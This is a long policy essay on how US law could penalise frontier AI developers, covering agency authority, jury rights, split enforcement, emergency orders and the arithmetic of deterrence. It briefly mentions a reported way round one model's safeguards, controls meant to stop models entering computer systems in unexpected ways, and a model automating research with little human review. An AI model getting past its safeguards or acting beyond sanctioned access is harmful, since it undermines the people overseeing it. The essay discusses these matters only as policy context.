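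An agency's expertise is no substitute for a grant of power from Congress. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an FCC rule that would have required digital televisions and recorders to obey a code against copying. The FCC had regulated broadcasting for seven decades and understood the technology, but Judge Harry Edwards wrote that Congress had never given it authority over devices when they were not receiving a broadcast.

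Congress wrote the same rule into the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 558(b), in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, allows no sanction "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The Act defines sanctions broadly to include fines, prohibitions, seizures and the loss of a licence, so an order to withdraw a model would normally count as one.

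A developer can face a penalty only if Congress specifies a duty, a consequence for breaching it, and an official who may impose that consequence or ask a court to. Moving functions between agencies supplies none of these. If CAISI's testers, who have no regulatory powers, moved to the Energy Department, they could still only ask developers for a model. Moving them to an agency that already punishes companies wouldn't help much, because its penalties are tied to other duties. For example, the SEC can penalise a company that misleads investors about its tests for biological risk, but not one that discloses that it ran none.

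Until 1984 Presidents had a statutory power to reorganise agencies, subject to a check by Congress, but they could not use it to give an agency a function that no statute had already authorised. President Nixon used this power in 1970 to assemble the EPA from parts of several departments. The EPA inherited the existing powers of those parts. It gained much stronger powers over air pollution only when Nixon signed a new Clean Air Act a few weeks after the agency opened.

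A President acting directly faces a similar limit. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him.

### Remedies that the text doesn't mention

An agency with power over a company may still lack a particular remedy. Scott Tucker's businesses made short-term loans and misled borrowers about what they would owe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, and a court ordered the defendants to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC had relied on a clause that lets it ask a court for a "permanent injunction", an order to stop doing something. For about four decades, it had persuaded courts that the clause also covered the return of money.

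In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek an injunction in court did not let it also seek money for consumers. The FTC could still stop unlawful conduct and seek money through other provisions, but those usually required a longer process and further proof. It lost a remedy that, by its own count, had returned $11.2 billion to consumers in the previous five years. The justices said the FTC could ask Congress for more authority. Three months later, the House passed a bill to restore the remedy, but the Senate never passed it.

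By the same reasoning, a frontier AI law that only let a regulator ask a court to halt a release would not let the regulator collect a fine. Long practice can't substitute for a grant from Congress either, so the current administration can't gain the power to impose penalties by repeatedly acting as though it had it.

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of ambiguous text in a law it administered. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. In that case, a Commerce Department agency had told some herring boats to carry outside observers and pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but didn't specify who would pay in that fishery.

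The justices left open who should pay and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute authorises, although they may find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, and judges must respect that, but they now decide whether Congress did so.

This matters for the July FRONTIER Act, which doesn't clearly penalise a developer for ignoring an assessor's corrections. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) found much the same gap in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, and warned that courts had become sceptical of agencies that stretch their rulemaking powers to fill such gaps. Adding a sentence to the statute that makes it a violation to ignore a required correction would be safer than relying on a regulation.

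### How grid standards became enforceable

The American electricity industry had safety standards for decades before anyone could enforce them. A blackout in November 1965 cut off power to about 30 million people in the Northeast and Ontario. Utilities responded in 1968 by founding the organisation that became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). It wrote rules on matters such as how quickly operators must make the system safe again after losing a power line. Utilities promised to follow the rules, and NERC could criticise those that did not, but it couldn't fine them.

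Voluntary standards worked well enough while most utilities were local monopolies with little reason to compete. In the 1990s the government opened wholesale electricity markets, and companies that had helped each other in emergencies became rivals. Advisers to the Energy Secretary and a panel that NERC convened both recommended binding rules. The Senate passed a reliability bill in 2000, but the House did not.

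On 14 August 2003, shortly after 2 p.m., alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that it had allowed to grow too close. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators didn't understand how serious the situation was and never cut demand around Cleveland and Akron, which might have contained the outage. By 4:13 p.m. about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

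A joint American and Canadian task force reported in April 2004 that breaches of NERC's voluntary rules had directly contributed to the blackout. For example, FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within the 30 minutes the rules allowed after the first line failed. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was for mandatory standards with penalties.

Congress granted this kind of power in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify a single electric reliability organisation, and FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes the standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a subject it has neglected. Either body can fine a company that breaks an approved standard, but NERC must first give notice and a chance for a hearing,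 and FERC can review its decision. The maximum fine was originally $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised it above $1.5 million by 2024.

The first 83 enforceable standards took effect in June 2007. Many restated the old voluntary rules, and NERC kept its central role, but the standards now had the force of law. In February 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled protective equipment while investigating a fault, causing a blackout across much of the state. The company agreed to a $25 million settlement in 2009, whereas under the voluntary system it would have owed NERC nothing.

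There is no clean measurement of compliance before and after 2007, because until then NERC depended largely on what utilities chose to disclose. Once fines were possible, utilities had a reason to search for their own violations, since reporting them early usually reduced the penalty. Recorded violations reached the thousands within a few years, probably more because detection improved than because behaviour got worse.

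Outages are a better guide. NERC's reports show that trees growing into major lines, the fault that started the 2003 blackout, became a rare cause of failure. No later North American grid failure has spread as far. But some of the improvement must come from better sensors and software, and enforceable standards didn't prevent a 2011 blackout that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest.

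After power plants in Texas froze in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended that owners prepare their equipment for cold weather, but no binding standard required it. In February 2021, frozen equipment and fuel shortages left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A joint inquiry found that some plants still had no winter plan. NERC had been able to issue fines for nearly 14 years when the storm hit, but it could not fine owners for ignoring a recommendation. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

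The comparison with AI is imperfect because electrical engineers had decades of agreed practice that Congress could make binding. Few practices in frontier AI safety are as well established, so a penalty could enforce the wrong precaution. This risk is a reason to begin with duties that are easy to define, such as reporting incidents and giving examiners access, but not to leave those duties voluntary.

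### How the White House has held back models

The executive branch has held back several models in 2026 without a frontier AI statute. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

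Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

The letter cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence for particular exports.

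The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that either one fits. The regulation covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered every foreign national. Using a model over the internet also may not count as an export. The user receives answers but never the model's weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

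In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal theory at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include some of a model's answers about cyberattacks. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law didn't cover it.

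On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Mythos 5 returned for about 100 vetted American institutions. Maldonado points out that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government.

The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. S&P Global reported that when lawmakers asked Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce's export-control chief, whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.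 The bureau could restrict the models, but it had no safety standard to apply to CAISI's results.

The administration did not need a letter to slow the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the company to stagger the release, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI began with a limited preview on 26 June. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a broad launch followed only after the administration gave the "green light" in early July. By mid-July, officials were also choosing which organisations got early access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

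The liberal Center for American Progress concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise argued that the supposedly voluntary order had set up a de facto system of involuntary approval. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the order's testing framework in August but had not released it by September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

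### What would happen if a developer refused

The newest demands come from the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a White House group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group oversees the September accord, which industry leaders signed separately from that day's executive order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

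The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), and they agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

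In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) stressed that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The force can't fine a company for missing a date. The risk a developer would face for refusing a government measure depends on the measure.

| Measure | Legal basis | Likely result of refusal |
|---|---|---|
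| Export-control letter to Anthropic | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Civil fines or prosecution, unless a court found that the law didn't cover access to a model |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's consent | No fine, but perhaps an export-control letter |
| Access for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | No fine under the order |
| External auditor by 31 December | Voluntary accord | No fine under the accord; bad publicity and possibly lost contracts |

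Anthropic had good reason to obey the letter. Congress has authorised civil fines of roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, for export violations, and prison for deliberate violations. It also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558(b). Commerce must still find its power in some statute, but a company has fewer ways to get a court to enforce that requirement. The one measure that forced a developer to withdraw a model depended on penalties that Congress had written for another purpose.

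If a signatory announced in January that it wouldn't hire an auditor, the SI Force could criticise it and the President could threaten it. Commerce could send another export-control letter, but it would have to explain why the lack of an auditor made access by foreigners dangerous. The FTC could argue that the company had deceived the public with its promise. After *AMG*, a first case of that kind would usually lead to an order to stop, with fines only if the company broke the order.

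A state might have the strongest case. If a large developer had promised in its published safety framework to use an auditor and then didn't, California's attorney general could sue it under SB 53. The law wouldn't cover a pledge made only to the White House.

The uncertainty affects developers too. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, includes a clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that handed over a model couldn't rely on the order to hold the government to the 30-day limit. A request is also hard to challenge, because a company that agrees to it has nothing to appeal.

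### Whether existing pressure is enough

Opponents of a new statute can point out that in about six months, with no new law from Congress, the government got one model taken offline within hours, persuaded OpenAI to delay another, and obtained dates for external audits from six companies. A statute could also lock in requirements that soon become outdated, whereas officials can revise a voluntary agreement quickly.

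Voluntary agreements work partly because companies expect something worse if they refuse. In May, sources at the leading developers told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). That pressure depends on how much the administration of the day seems to care. It also misses some companies, such as Microsoft, which agreed to CAISI's tests in May but is not one of the accord's six signatories. Voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow, as ARI (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders in September.

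The audits are a good test of the voluntary approach. Developers hire the auditors, who may go easy on them, as IVOs might. If the first audits name specific failures and the developers correct them, that worry will look too pessimistic. But outsiders will have no way to tell whether this happened unless the developers publish the results.

Procurement gives the government more formal leverage. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A contract can require an audit, and a contractor that falsely certifies one can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. These requirements and penalties need no new statute, because the company accepts the audit duty in return for payment.

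But a developer can give up the contract. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, which was about as much pressure as a customer can apply. Anthropic fought the designation in court and released Fable 5 four months later. The government then turned to export controls to stop it. Procurement works best for making the government's own systems safe, and it gives the government little power over a company that can prosper without federal business.

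Export controls carry serious penalties, so they are the best evidence for the opposing view, but they fit the risks poorly. A developer that uses a dangerous model only in its American offices, with American staff, may export nothing, even if the model is automating AI research with little human review. Controls on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that those employees could include the researchers needed to fix the problem. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a company has published them.

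Commerce could try to write safety duties into export licences, for example by requiring an audit before foreigners may use a model. This would stretch the statute further, and after *Loper Bright* a court hearing the case would not have to defer to the department's reading of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls such uses of existing powers "ad hoc legal contortions".

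Other old statutes can support narrower duties. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duty had a statutory basis, though critics thought it stretched the law. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. An existing law can give a President some power over developers, but it doesn't oblige the next President to use it.

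Liability needs no regulator, because people harmed by a model can sue its developer under ordinary state law. The threat of a lawsuit also applies to dangers that no official has foreseen. It works less well when the damage would exceed what the developer owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $200 billion could pay to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would want the company to spend up to that amount. But the company can lose only $200 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million and it has no financial reason to spend more than that. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

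Liability also does nothing about a weak safety threshold until somebody is hurt, and victims would have to prove that the model contributed to the harm. A fine for skipping a test avoids both problems because skipping the test is itself the violation.

These sources of pressure are therefore useful additions to penalties but poor substitutes for them. Only a statute can make every frontier developer report, admit examiners and follow its own framework even when no official is alarmed. A statute can also limit the government. Maldonado wants developers to get written notice, a chance to fix the problem and a right of appeal before a shutdown, and wants the government to try narrower remedies first unless there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm. War on the Rocks published a similar call for a review agency with emergency powers designed for AI.

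A statute wouldn't guarantee enforcement, because a President who disliked the penalties could leave them unused, much as the current one could drop the accord. But the duties would remain in law, and a developer deciding whether to skip a test would have to consider that the next administration might penalize it. Federal law generally allows five years to bring a case for a civil fine, which is longer than a presidential term.

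## Who should hold the penalty power, and how large penalties should be

Suppose Congress prohibits a developer from skipping a safety test it promised in its framework. Someone then has to decide whether the developer skipped the test, set a fine and collect it. Congress could let the regulator do all of this, leave it to the Justice Department to prove the case in court, or create a separate tribunal to hear the regulator's charges.

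Letting the regulator impose fines directly is the quickest option. Its staff already know the facts, and a $20,000 fine for a report filed two days late isn't worth a federal lawsuit. But the same office may have written the rule, found the breach and chosen the punishment, so a developer with a good defence would have to persuade the office that accused it.

The Justice Department has no rule of its own to defend, but it has thousands of other cases and probably few lawyers who could explain to a judge why a test of hacking ability was inadequate. A tribunal could be both independent and expert, but only if it had enough cases to keep good members. With about five leading developers to judge, an AI tribunal might go a year without one.

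### Which fines need a jury

The Constitution limits how far Congress can rely on fines that agencies impose directly. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, who ran two hedge funds, of misleading their investors. Since 2010 the SEC had been able to seek fines in such cases before its own administrative judges, and in 2020 it ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had a right to a jury trial.

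The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials for the kinds of suit that common-law courts traditionally heard. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that historically only those courts could impose fines meant to punish, and that the SEC's charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let a federal agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. Roberts distinguished it because workplace safety rules created new duties that resembled a building code more than anything in the common law. He also called part of its reasoning circular, so relying on *Atlas Roofing* for a new statute is risky.

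A duty to report an AI incident within 72 hours is new in the same way, so a regulator might still be able to fine a developer directly for missing the deadline. Lying in the report is much closer to fraud. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a bill Senate negotiators were drafting in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies. That duty could raise the same problem, because failing to take reasonable care is the core of negligence, a familiar common-law claim. The gravest charges against a developer would therefore probably need a jury, whichever agency brought them.

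The FCC can order a company to pay a penalty before a jury hears the case. In 2024 it ordered the largest mobile carriers to pay nearly $200 million for selling access to their customers' locations, including $57 million from AT&T and $47 million from Verizon. To have a jury consider the facts afresh, a carrier must refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue. If it pays, it can appeal immediately, but only to judges.

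AT&T and Verizon paid and appealed, arguing that *Jarkesy* made the fines unconstitutional. In 2025 one appeals court threw out AT&T's fine. Two others upheld the fines against Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that the carriers could have had a jury trial if they had refused to pay. The dispute then went to the Supreme Court as *FCC v. AT&T*.

Even where courts accept this procedure, a company can get a jury only by defying an official finding that it broke the law and then waiting, perhaps for years, to see whether the government sues. Congress can avoid this problem by putting the trial first. The regulator would investigate, decide whether it believed a violation had occurred and propose an amount, and a court would impose the fine.

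An order to stop using a model differs from a fine because it is meant to prevent harm rather than to punish. Courts have traditionally issued such orders without juries. A statute could therefore let a regulator halt a model immediately while leaving every large fine to a court.

### Split enforcement in workplace safety

Under split enforcement, one agency makes rules and brings charges, and another decides the cases. Congress adopted this arrangement for workplace safety in 1970 as a compromise, because business groups objected to letting the Labor Department write the rules, inspect workplaces and judge violations.

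OSHA, the Labor Department's safety agency, writes standards, inspects employers and proposes fines. An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. If it does, an administrative judge at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission hears the case, the three commissioners may review the decision, and the losing side can go to a federal appeals court.

This arrangement raises the question of whose reading of a rule counts when the two agencies disagree. OSHA inspectors found that CF&I, a steel company in Colorado, had given 28 workers respirators that didn't fit, which exposed them to dangerous fumes from coke ovens. The Labor Secretary proposed a $10,000 fine. The commission threw out the citation because it thought that the cited rule only required employers to train workers to use respirators, and that a separate rule covered fit.

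In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), a unanimous Supreme Court held that judges should defer to the Secretary's reading if it was reasonable. The Secretary had written the rule, knew what problem it was meant to solve, and saw far more workplaces than the commission, which dealt only with citations that employers contested. In the Court's view, Congress had created the commission to find facts and apply the rules neutrally, not to make policy.

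The Court narrowed this kind of deference in 2019. Judges now defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule remains ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it themselves, and only if the reading reflects the agency's expertise and gives fair warning. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes, but not to their readings of their own rules.

Under *Martin*, a frontier AI regulator with its own tribunal would keep much of its control over what the standards require. If a standard called for "adequate" testing of cyber capability, the tribunal would decide what the developer had done, while the regulator would have the stronger claim to decide what "adequate" meant. A developer that disputed an unclear standard might therefore not get a fresh judgement on its meaning.

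The case is less helpful for a divided design, because the Court relied on the Labor Secretary both writing and enforcing the rules. If NIST wrote the standards and another agency brought the charges, each could claim that its reading should prevail, and Congress would have to choose between them. Congress changed a similar arrangement in 2012, when it deleted a clause that had bound the NTSB to the FAA's interpretations in pilots' appeals against the loss of their licences.

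A separate tribunal can also stop working if its seats go unfilled. The OSHA review commission, which needs two members to act, lost its quorum in April 2023 and had no members by the end of April 2025. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases, but appeals to the commissioners stalled. An employer generally doesn't have to fix a hazard while contesting the citation in good faith, so a stalled appeal can leave workers exposed. A President who disliked AI penalties could leave a tribunal's seats empty without firing anyone. Congress should at least make sure that an order to halt a dangerous model stays in force while the developer challenges it.

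### When the body that finds a breach can't punish it

The choice of who imposes penalties affects consolidated and divided designs differently.

| | Consolidated design | Divided design |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator fines directly** | Fast, but one office writes the rule, finds the breach and sets the fine | Congress must choose one body to impose fines, and that body needs the others' evidence |
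| **Justice Department sues** | Adds an outside check, but the regulator can't be sure that its cases will go ahead | Technical bodies needn't punish anyone, but prosecutors must build a case from several agencies' files |
| **Separate tribunal decides** | Separates judging from rule-making, although the regulator's reading of its rules may still prevail | Congress must name one body to bring charges and one whose reading of the rules counts |

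The July FRONTIER Act consolidates most functions in Commerce but leaves penalties to the courts. Under the U.S. House text, neither the Under Secretary nor any private assessor can fine a developer. The federal Attorney General, and any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the developers' reports, can sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. Suing in federal court avoids the problem in *Jarkesy* because the defendant can ask for a jury.

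The bill handles the evidence less well, because its compliance audits have much the same redaction problem as Illinois's. If a developer redacts the auditor's account of a skipped test, it must send the full text to the Under Secretary, who can't sue. The Attorney General can sue but may request only a redacted report. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to pass on the redacted passage or refer the case.

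The IVOs, which judge adequacy for the largest developers, have a clearer route because they may refer violations of the assessment rules to the federal Attorney General and the participating states. The Attorney General can also demand their full reports. But an IVO must make a referral only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and that referral goes to the Commerce Secretary. An IVO that wants to keep its client may prefer not to report a lesser violation to prosecutors.

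It is also unclear whether a developer could be fined for a framework that is too weak. The penalty clause covers breaches of the section on frameworks and reports. That section lists the subjects a framework must address but doesn't expressly require the framework to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan assumes in its summary that it does. A developer facing a large fine would raise this point, and adding one sentence would settle it.

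State attorneys general provide some protection against an inactive Justice Department, but the federal government can still block them. If the federal Attorney General sues, the states can't start a case over the same violations, and any case they have already started must pause. It can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue first and agree to a small fine.

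When an agency depends on somebody else to collect its fines, most of the money may go unpaid. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had ordered illegal robocallers to pay $208.4 million since 2015 and that the government had collected $6,790. The FCC had no power to enforce its own orders and passed unpaid fines to the Justice Department. The comparison exaggerates the problem because many of the callers were small or hard to find, unlike frontier developers, but a fine that nobody pursues won't deter a rich company either.

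Congress could adopt the compromise it uses for the FTC. When the FTC wants a civil fine, it generally has to offer the case to the Justice Department first. If the department doesn't act within 45 days, the FTC may sue in its own name. An AI regulator with the same right would still have to convince a court, but its cases wouldn't end just because the Justice Department had other priorities. In a divided design, the testing agency could give its evidence to whichever body held this power and keep its own role technical. The protection would be weaker against a President who opposed the case, since he could direct both the Justice Department and the body with the power to sue.

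### Penalties and emergency orders in the federal proposals

The proposals differ much more in their penalties than in their choice of regulator. Hashim and colleagues give no fine amounts for the three bills of late 2026, so for those bills the table lists only the other consequences they describe. A dash means that their comparison, or Hashim's critique of Anthropic's draft, describes no penalty.

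| Proposal | Penalties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for registration failures; up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, with prison for wilful defiance | The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | – | The government can block dangerous models |
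| Schiff's MONITOR Act | No release without approval | The regulator can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, with emergency powers almost at once |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | At least $1 million a day | Bars release by developers that don't take part in testing, but has no separate emergency order |
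| Anthropic's leaked draft | – | The government can block a model above a level of risk fixed by Congress |
| ARI's blueprint | Penalties for noncompliance, knowingly false filings and missing records, with no amounts | Senior officials can order a halt, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine, while the July FRONTIER Act sets a maximum. A minimum prevents an official from letting a favoured company off with a token fine. But it also forces a court to impose at least $1 million for even a trivial violation, which may make officials reluctant to bring the case.

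The SAFE AI Act's liability rule works through private lawsuits, so it needs no decision by a regulator. But like other liability, it applies only after someone has been harmed.

The July bill has the most detailed emergency procedure. The Commerce Secretary may issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow this. Once the order is issued, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, so if both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have only about five days left to issue a final order.

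A developer can't challenge the provisional order in court until there is a final order, except by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. Commerce could therefore keep a model offline for six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it. The federal district court in Washington can review the final order, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court may overturn it only on limited grounds, for example if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

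ARI would involve a court much sooner. Its blueprint would let only senior officials in offices named by statute issue an emergency order, which could halt development, require a particular safeguard or recall a model already in use. The order would take effect immediately. If the government asked for an extension within 72 hours, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but it would lapse if the court took too long. The court could extend the order only if there was substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent.

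I prefer ARI's early review, although three days is very little time to prepare evidence about an unfamiliar model. One authority with its own testers might manage it. In a divided design, the official who issued the order might still be waiting for another agency's test results when the three days ran out. Congress could address this by requiring the testers to send their evidence directly to the court, or by allowing a week.

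The July bill could discourage the department from developing good tests. A final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, and the assessment must apply those methods. Congress could fix this by requiring a technical assessment for every final order.

The bill would also restrict the kind of improvised action that took Anthropic's models offline in June. If a federal official limited a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk but didn't follow the emergency procedure, the order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. This protection depends on the official's reason, so an export-control letter based on some other national security concern might still be valid.

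### The deterrence sum

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning about deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The fine must therefore be at least the gain divided by that chance to deter the violation.

Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model before finishing a required safety test, and there is a 20 percent chance that the government will find out and win its case. To offset the expected gain, the fine must reach $2.5 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.2). At the July bill's maximum of $1 million per day, a single violation would have to last 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to reach that amount. The government generally has only five years to seek a fine, so even a violation that never stopped would lead to a fine of at most about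 $1.8 billion.

Real violations would probably be much shorter. If the developer finished the test 60 days after release, the maximum penalty for that violation would be $60 million. The developer would gain more than it paid, even if it were certain to be penalized. A single failure can breach several duties, but the maximum would reach $2.5 billion only if there were about 42 simultaneous violations over those 60 days.

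The bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, which could shorten the period in which the developer profits. The last column of the table shows the effect if the government withdraws the model as soon as it detects the violation, by which point the developer has made a quarter of its $500 million gain. If nobody detects the violation, the developer keeps the full $500 million.

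| Chance of detection and a successful case | Fine needed | Days at $1 million a day | Fine needed if the government also withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.5 billion | 2,500 | $2.1 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | 1,000 | $625 million |
| 80% | $625 million | 625 | $250 million |
| 100% | $500 million | 500 | $125 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 20 to 80 percent cuts the fine needed to deter a violation by three-quarters, and by almost nine-tenths if the government also withdraws the model. Good examiners can therefore provide much of the deterrence that people expect from fines, but the power to withdraw a model makes little difference if nobody notices the violation.

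Employees are often the best source of evidence about a skipped test. The July bill lets members of the public report safety incidents in confidence, but it doesn't protect an employee from being fired for doing so. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. With a similar reward, larger fines could help expose violations by giving employees more reason to come forward.

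The July bill's fines for defying an emergency order are more realistic. The public can usually see whether a released model is still available, so detection is nearly certain, though secret use inside the company would be much harder to detect. At $10 million a day, the fine would cancel a $500 million gain in 50 days. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to, could also face up to 10 years in prison, a penalty the company can't take on for its executives.

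The $500 million gain and the chances of detection are hypothetical. A developer caught skipping a test would lose more than the fine, since customers might leave, employees might resign and victims might sue. Those losses reduce the fine needed to deter it. But an early release might also win customers who stay for years, so the gain could be much larger. The EU ties its maximum fine to a company's worldwide turnover, which at least lets the penalty grow with the business. Congress could instead let courts fine a developer a multiple of what it gained.

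### The case against very large fines

A larger fine gives a developer more reason to hide a violation. Suppose a developer could halve the chance of detection, from 20 to 10 percent, by spending $20 million on keeping awkward discussions out of writing and restricting access to test results. This would reduce the expected penalty by only $5 million if the fine were $50 million, so it wouldn't be worth the cost. But if the fine were $2.5 billion, it would reduce the expected penalty from $500 million to $250 million, half of what the developer gained by breaking the rule. Doubling the fine to compensate would make concealment even more valuable.

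Honest mistakes create a similar problem. If a developer discovers that its staff accidentally skipped a test, and it faces a 20 percent chance of a $2.5 billion fine, staying silent has an expected cost of $500 million. A company that considers only money will report the mistake only if reporting costs less. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a law can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence by charging those who report themselves roughly the expected cost of silence, which here means a discount of about 80 percent.

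Since the 1970s, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within 10 days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, provided the violation wasn't a crime and didn't cause an accident. People trust the system partly because NASA can't punish them. That is a good reason to let one body receive near-miss reports while another holds the penalty power, although a frontier developer would be harder to keep anonymous than one pilot among hundreds of thousands.

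Very large fines could also make developers too cautious. If a company that had followed every rule still faced a 2 percent chance of wrongly losing a $2.5 billion case, each release would carry an expected cost of $50 million. The company might delay a useful medical model for months to reduce that risk. Some delay may be worthwhile, given the dangers, but a fine designed to stop deliberate violations isn't a good way to decide how long the delay should be.

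The developer might also protect itself by promising less. Under the July bill, a large developer must follow its own framework, so the government could later accuse it of breaking any precise commitment it makes. A promise to run a named test before every release is easy to enforce, so the company would be safer promising only "appropriate testing", which is much less useful to the public. Minimum standards would limit how far developers could weaken their commitments, but only if the standards were specific and clearly enforceable.

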